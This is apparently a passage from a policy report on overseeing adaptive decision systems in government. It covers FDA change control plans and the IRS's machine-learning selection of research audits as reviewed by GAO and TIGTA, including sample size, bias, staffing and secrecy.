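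The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the planned changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can cover updates that software makes automatically. The company doesn't need a new application for changes within the plan, but may need one for changes outside it.

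The approach resembles the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes, but here the regulator examines the plan before the company can use it. A public agency could have an independent reviewer examine its specification in advance, even if no law required it.

The testing part of the FDA's model is harder to transfer. A company can test a new version of a scan-reading program on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, and withhold the update if it does worse. An employment office can't test a new rule for assigning people to programs this way, because it knows only how each person fared in the program they attended. It would have to estimate the new rule's performance by reweighting past results.

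The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, is also developing a guideline on adaptive trials, called E20. In a September 2026 editorial, Robertson and colleagues cited it as a consultation draft, which they had last checked in May. The draft covers changes that researchers plan before a trial and base on interim results. It addresses, among other things, limiting false conclusions, producing reliable estimates and protecting the trial's integrity.

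Those principles would serve a public agency well, but the guideline is meant for trials that end in a decision about one drug. An employment office may run its system for ten years, while the programs, the applicants and the labor market all change. Approval of the system should therefore expire after a set period, so that officials have to justify the reward and the limits again.

### Explaining why the rule moved

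Most of these duties concern explaining either a single decision or the system as a whole. An applicant can't learn from either kind of explanation why this month's rule differs from last month's. To show why, the office could keep a short log of each update that separates the effects of new results, corrected data, expired data and changes made by staff.

In the employment example, version 18 of the rule was based on 22 successes among 40 people in A and 18 among 34 in B, so A's share was 56 percent. Over the next week, A had 8 successes in 10 new results and B had 2 in 6. These 16 results account for the whole rise in A's share to 76 percent.

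Even when the cause of a change is known, the change may reflect chance rather than something true that the system learned. If both programs placed exactly half of their participants, 16 new results would still raise A's share by this much about once in 28 weeks. An office that updated eight such groups every week would see a jump like this about once a month. An official who announced each time that A had proved better for that group would often be mistaking luck for a real difference between the programs.

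The Oralytics team tested for this problem by rerunning its algorithm 500 times in simulated trials where prompts made no difference in a given situation. In the real trial, the algorithm seemed to learn that morning prompts helped patients who had been brushing poorly, had received many prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The simulations produced very similar patterns, so Trella and colleagues concluded that this result was probably due to chance. The test did support an effect for evening prompts to patients who had brushed poorly and received few prompts. An agency could run the same test before telling the public what its system had learned.

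### How tightly to limit change

Strict limits on how a system can change make it easier to explain but can remove much of the benefit of learning. Suppose program A gets 50 percent of people into work, program B gets 40 percent, and the office places 400 people a month. If the office could raise A's share of placements from 50 to 90 percent at once, it would produce 128 more jobs over eight months than an equal lottery. If the rules let the share rise by only five points a month after the first month, it would produce only 56 more.

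Such a cap also limits the damage when early results are misleading. If the office favored B by mistake and took two months to notice, it would lose 32 jobs without the cap and two with it. But even if the chance of such a mistake were 10 percent, the cap would lose far more jobs on average than it saved. The balance would be different if a mistake could kill someone, or if the office took a year to notice it.

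A cap would have been especially damaging at the Greek border, where the system had to respond to outbreaks within days. Requiring officials to approve every change would have done similar damage, because much of the system's advantage came from using fresh test results.

In the employment example, a probability floor gives up less of the gain than a cap on the speed of change. With a floor of 10 percent, the office keeps four-fifths of the gain it would get by sending everyone to the better program, and with a floor of 25 percent it keeps half. Unlike a cap, a floor also keeps producing the data that would reveal a mistake. The office could therefore let the odds move freely above the floor and require approval for changes to the reward, the inputs or the floor itself.

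## What auditors found in the US tax audit sample

A probability floor can produce the data needed to reveal a mistake, but someone still has to analyze them. The IRS has faced this problem since tax year 2019, when it began using machine-learning models to help choose its research audits, partly so that the models could learn from the results. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines how the IRS designed, documented and planned to test this system.

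### What the research audits are for

The National Research Program audits a sample of individual tax returns for each tax year. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap and improper payments of tax credits, and to update the models it uses to select returns for ordinary audits. A flaw in the sample can therefore distort official statistics and affect who gets audited later.

Under the old method, the IRS sorted returns into groups by characteristics such as income, self-employment and claims for tax credits, then picked returns at random from each group. The sample contained about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and about 4,000 by 2017. The IRS blamed declining resources for the last reduction, which came before it used machine learning to choose the sample.

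The results take years to arrive. In October 2022, the IRS estimated that the tax gap for 2014 to 2016 had averaged $496 billion a year. It later projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021 by assuming that people still complied at the earlier rates. The projection therefore cannot show whether evasion has become more common.

### The 2019 redesign

For tax year 2019, the IRS chose 8,000 returns, half by the old method and half with the help of the new models. The models predicted how likely each return was to break the rules and how much an audit might change the tax due.

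| Sample for 2019 | Returns | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4,000 | At random within groups of similar taxpayers |
| Learning sample | 1,500 | At random within groups based partly on how much an audit might teach the models |
| High-yield sample | 2,500 | By the likelihood of a large change in tax |

The learning sample is a form of exploration. The IRS uses it to look for kinds of noncompliance that are new or that research audits have not found recently. Because every return has some chance of selection, the IRS can also use this sample to estimate noncompliance in the whole population. The high-yield sample is closer to exploitation, because the IRS selects it from the remaining returns to look for large amounts of unpaid tax. The bin method that Henderson and colleagues simulated also combines random audits with high-yield ones.

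The sample was meant to adapt as the models trained on newer audits, but audits are slow. Results from 2019, the first year, were still incomplete in October 2023, and officials expected to have them all in late 2024 or soon after. Before it had all of those results, the IRS used the models to choose 1,500 returns for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021. It skipped the high-yield sample for 2020 because of a pandemic backlog.

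Running both methods on 2019 returns was a good test, because both samples came from the same taxpayers under the same tax law. But the IRS stopped using the old method after that year, before it could complete the comparison. Officials told GAO that preliminary data showed the new process working as intended. They could still return to the old method until the evaluation was finished, but did not plan to.

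The IRS can therefore check whether the two methods give the same answer only on the 2019 returns, by comparing the 4,000 sampled with the old method to the 1,500 in the learning sample. If both were simple random samples and half of all returns contained an error, this comparison would measure any difference in the estimated error rate to within about 3 percentage points. That could reveal a large fault in the new method, but not one that affected only a small group of taxpayers.

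### What GAO found in 2024

GAO found that the IRS's documents lacked some of the information an analyst would need to run or update the models. Drafts described several possible designs without recording which one officials had chosen. The finished technical documents included a step for splitting the data but did not explain how to do it. The IRS had not written down how it set the risk levels that the models used to sort returns, when it would update the models, or how it would check them after an update.

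Officials said they had not finished the documents partly because the redesign was still a pilot. But a year earlier, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) had listed it as in production, and the IRS was using no other method. Pilot status is a poor reason to postpone the documents, because an agency needs them to judge whether the pilot worked.

The gaps also limited what GAO could test. Its staff read documents, interviewed officials, attended quarterly briefings and looked at the IRS's figures on audit results. They could establish that the records were incomplete, but not whether the models had chosen the right returns. An outside reviewer trying to repeat a selection would have needed the same missing instructions as the IRS's own analysts.

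GAO also found no plan for evaluating the new method. Officials intended to compare the average change in tax, the results of audits in each sample, and the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. But they had set no targets, so they had not specified which results would lead them to keep, change or abandon the method.

These measures mainly show how well the samples find unpaid tax. The program must also measure noncompliance, and a sample can do one task well and the other badly, as greedy selection did in the simulation by Henderson and colleagues. A better evaluation would also compare the old method's estimates and margins of error with those from the learning sample.

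### Fewer low-income claimants in the sample

The smaller sample particularly limits what the IRS can learn about the earned income tax credit, which goes to low- and moderate-income workers. The research audits once included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the credit, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. If that number had fallen only in proportion to the whole sample, which shrank from about 14,000 returns to 4,000, roughly 700 would have remained. The smaller overall sample therefore explains most of the decline, but probably not all of it.

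If a quarter of these claims contain an error, a random sample of 2,500 would measure that share to within about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 3.8. The reduction means fewer intrusive audits of claimants whom the IRS may have no reason to suspect, but it also means officials and Congress know less about how often claims are wrong.

The public can't easily see this loss of precision because the IRS publishes its tax-gap estimates without margins of error. Officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate more uncertain and that they hoped to add data from ordinary audits. But those audits are not random, so adding their data could introduce bias that weighting might not fully remove.

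### What the IRS had fixed by April 2026

The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations. While reviewing the draft report, it filled two other gaps by listing who was responsible for each step and documenting the models' variables and code. The web page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) tracks later progress. The table shows the April 2026 status of the five recommendations about the models.

| What GAO asked the IRS to document | Status | Progress |
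|---|---|---|
| Design choices and risk levels | Implemented | The IRS recorded the options it had considered and chosen |
| Technical specifications | Implemented | The finished documents explain how to split the data |
| How to update the selection process | Implemented | A memo calls for a yearly check of the models' performance |
| How to validate updated models | Partly addressed | The IRS listed the models' limitations but put work on a validation process on hold |
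| How to evaluate the redesign | Partly addressed | The IRS wrote a plan in October 2024 but had not documented a further part of it |

The completed work makes it easier for a new analyst to run the models in the same way as before, but the work to establish whether the models perform well is unfinished. In May 2025, officials said they had paused validation because of competing priorities. The evaluation plan adds a useful comparison between the predicted and actual numbers of no-change audits for each sampling method. It also lists factors that officials will weigh together, with no single factor deciding the outcome. This leaves room for judgment, but it also makes it easier for officials to justify a decision they have already made.

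The IRS also declined to set a timetable for revising its risk levels. Officials said they would revise them when new data showed a need. Waiting for new data is sensible if someone checks the data regularly, because a fixed date could force an unnecessary change or delay an urgent one.

### Models that did not learn from audits

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reviewed several models that help choose ordinary audits or the issues to examine in them. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes models for individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships.

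The models for individuals and corporations calculate an expected amount for each line of a tax return, based on how the lines usually relate to one another. The further the reported amount is from the expected one, the higher the risk score. The IRS reruns the models for individuals about six times for each tax year as more returns come in, so their scores change in response to new filings rather than audit findings. TIGTA wrote that the models "do not always incorporate examination results."

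An unusual tax return can be honest. A bakery with high delivery costs might stand out every year, and a model that ignored audit results would keep flagging it even if every audit found its accounts in order. However, ignoring audit results also protects a model from feedback loops.

TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models, for example by dropping issues that repeatedly led to no extra tax. This would reduce pointless audits, but the IRS would collect less evidence about the dropped issues. Two existing practices could help by revealing noncompliance that the models miss. Auditors may examine issues that the individual model did not suggest, and the IRS has been reviewing a sample of partnership returns that its model rated as free of risk.

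The IRS could not readily show that the models had improved its audits. Its large-business division had no specific data on the results of audits chosen with the corporate model, and the first 82 partnership audits were still open. Before launch, the IRS ran a controlled trial comparing human reviewers with the model that suggests issues on individual returns. It tested the corporate model only on past audits and did not pilot the partnership model.

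For the individual model, officials estimated about $26 million a year in extra tax assessments from moving 14 employees from sorting returns to auditing them. This figure measures the value of the employees' time and does not show that the model chose better issues than they had.

The IRS was still piloting a separate model for choosing which individuals to audit. The model produced more assessed tax per hour of audit work than existing methods, but also more audits that changed nothing. A revenue official might consider this a success even though taxpayers with correct returns would be more likely to be audited. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model. It agreed to measure the other models' performance and feed audit results back into them, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

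### Possible bias in auditing tax-credit claims

In April 2024, GAO reported separately on the Dependent Database, a program that chooses which claims for refundable tax credits to audit. People can receive these credits even if they owe no tax. According to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, GAO found that some of the program's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The Journal of Accountancy reports that officials met every year to review the program but did not consider all the inputs and assumptions that could affect its fairness.

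GAO warned that the scores could skew selection. A difference in scores between women and men does not prove that either group is audited too often, because their error rates might also differ. To find out, the IRS would have to compare audit rates with error rates among similar claimants, and it would need random audits to estimate those error rates.

A 2023 Stanford-led study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of others, mainly among people who claimed the earned income tax credit. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) noted that the IRS's and Treasury's own research had confirmed the disparity. The IRS does not ask for people's race, so these figures rely on estimates of race.

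TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reviews the IRS's response. The agency cut the number of these audits, introduced a new scoring model and planned tests of two machine-learning models. One test follows up on the Stanford finding that auditing more complex returns, with larger amounts of unpaid tax, could both raise revenue and reduce the disparity. But the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity or decided how it would use the test results. It agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

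Missing records may account for part of the disparity. To check whether a child qualifies a parent for the credit, the IRS uses outside data that link parents to children by Social Security number. Fathers' numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic families than for white ones. Even under a rule that doesn't mention race, a missing number can count as a sign of a false claim. TIGTA reports that the IRS thinks these gaps have probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers.

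The smaller research sample makes this harder to investigate. If 100 of 500 sampled claimants were Black and a quarter of their claims contained errors, the IRS could measure their error rate only to within about 8.5 percentage points. With 500 Black claimants in a sample of 2,500, it could measure the rate to within 3.8 points.

Even random audits can give a model misleading data, because auditors find some errors more easily than others. The IRS adjusts for this by comparing what different auditors find, assuming that auditors who find less are missing something. GAO reports that the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals fail to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The adjustment's effect differs greatly by type of income.

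| Source of unpaid tax | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Earned income tax credit | $24 billion (17% of total) | $28 billion (10%) |
| Business income | $48 billion (33%) | $130 billion (47%) |

The redesign trains its models on the noncompliance auditors found in past research audits. If the adjusted figures are right, a model trained this way would overestimate noncompliance in low-income credit claims and underestimate it in business income. The adjustment is uncertain, and GAO asked the IRS to investigate the reasons for it. That recommendation was still open in April 2026. The smaller sample makes the adjustment method harder to apply, because the method works best when each auditor has examined many returns with the same items.

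### Staff losses and later reports

By 2025 the IRS had fewer people to finish the work GAO and TIGTA had asked for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors.

Losing auditors also reduces the data models can learn from, so a learning system can get worse even if its code stays the same. Officials told GAO that fewer audits could leave them without enough results to train new models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law. One team said it could not validate a new AI tool because too few staff remained to collect the audit results.

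In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI systems after federal guidance changed. IRS (2026), a policy issued in February 2026, restored independent reviews for high-impact uses and classifies any AI that influences who gets audited as high-impact by default. High-impact systems must follow the minimum practices in OMB's memorandum M-25-21. An official may decide that a particular system is not high-impact, but others must review that decision. Treasury can also waive requirements, and the IRS can exempt pilots from some of them. The research sample shows the danger of exempting pilots, since the IRS still called that system a pilot years after it had become the only method in use.

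Later reports suggest that the problems have continued. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a September report that found hundreds of AI uses at the agency, some without a risk assessment. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. Fewer auditors would collect less even with perfect selection models, so the drop does not show that the models failed.

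### How much the IRS should keep secret

Tax agencies have a good reason to keep some details of audit selection secret. If the IRS announced that deductions above $5,000 triggered an audit, some people would claim $4,900. Audits might then find few violations above the limit, and a learning system might rate large deductions as low risk while the evasion continued below it.

The IRS withholds much more than thresholds from the public. GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as exempt from public reporting, 46 because they were sensitive, 10 because they were research and nine for both reasons. It could have disclosed the other 61, but only 25 of those appeared as individual entries in Treasury's public inventory in January 2026. Officials said Treasury or the staff responsible for the systems had asked to withhold some of them. FedScoop searched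 the IRS's public list for "collections" and "enforcement" and got no results.

GAO then published details of 57 uses itself in a companion to its report, GAO (2026), so the IRS's reasons for secrecy cannot explain all the gaps in Treasury's list.

The IRS's criminal investigators left several AI tools out of even the agency's confidential inventory, partly because they did not want to reveal information to people outside law enforcement. As a result, the officials responsible for overseeing AI did not know about these tools and could not check them. The IRS had also developed a tool to choose returns for research audits, and two other units were using it to choose enforcement audits, but the inventory listed these as a single use. GAO argued for separate entries because the risks and benefits can change when a tool serves a new purpose. The IRS disagreed, arguing that the goals were similar.

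Confidential reviews are a reasonable compromise when publication would help people evade tax. GAO and TIGTA can examine details that the public cannot. The Stanford-led study also shows that researchers can uncover a serious disparity without the IRS publishing its selection formula. But confidential reviews depend on complete records, and the public has to take much of the evidence on trust. For example, TIGTA's report on audit-selection models states that the IRS had tested the corporate model on past audits, but the passage that follows is blacked out in the published version.

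The case for secrecy is much weaker for random audits. Knowing that every return has some chance of selection does not help anyone avoid an audit, and it may deter evasion. The IRS could publish the size of each research sample, the share chosen at random and the margins of error. It could also publish no-change rates and the results for broad demographic groups, after checking that results for small groups did not reveal anything about individuals. Taxpayers could not use any of these figures to work out how large a false deduction they could safely claim.

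Details too risky to publish now may be safe to publish later. An agency that changes its rule every year could release retired versions once they no longer resembled the current one. This would not work for the Dependent Database if scores from 2001 are still in use, because the old rule would reveal the present one.
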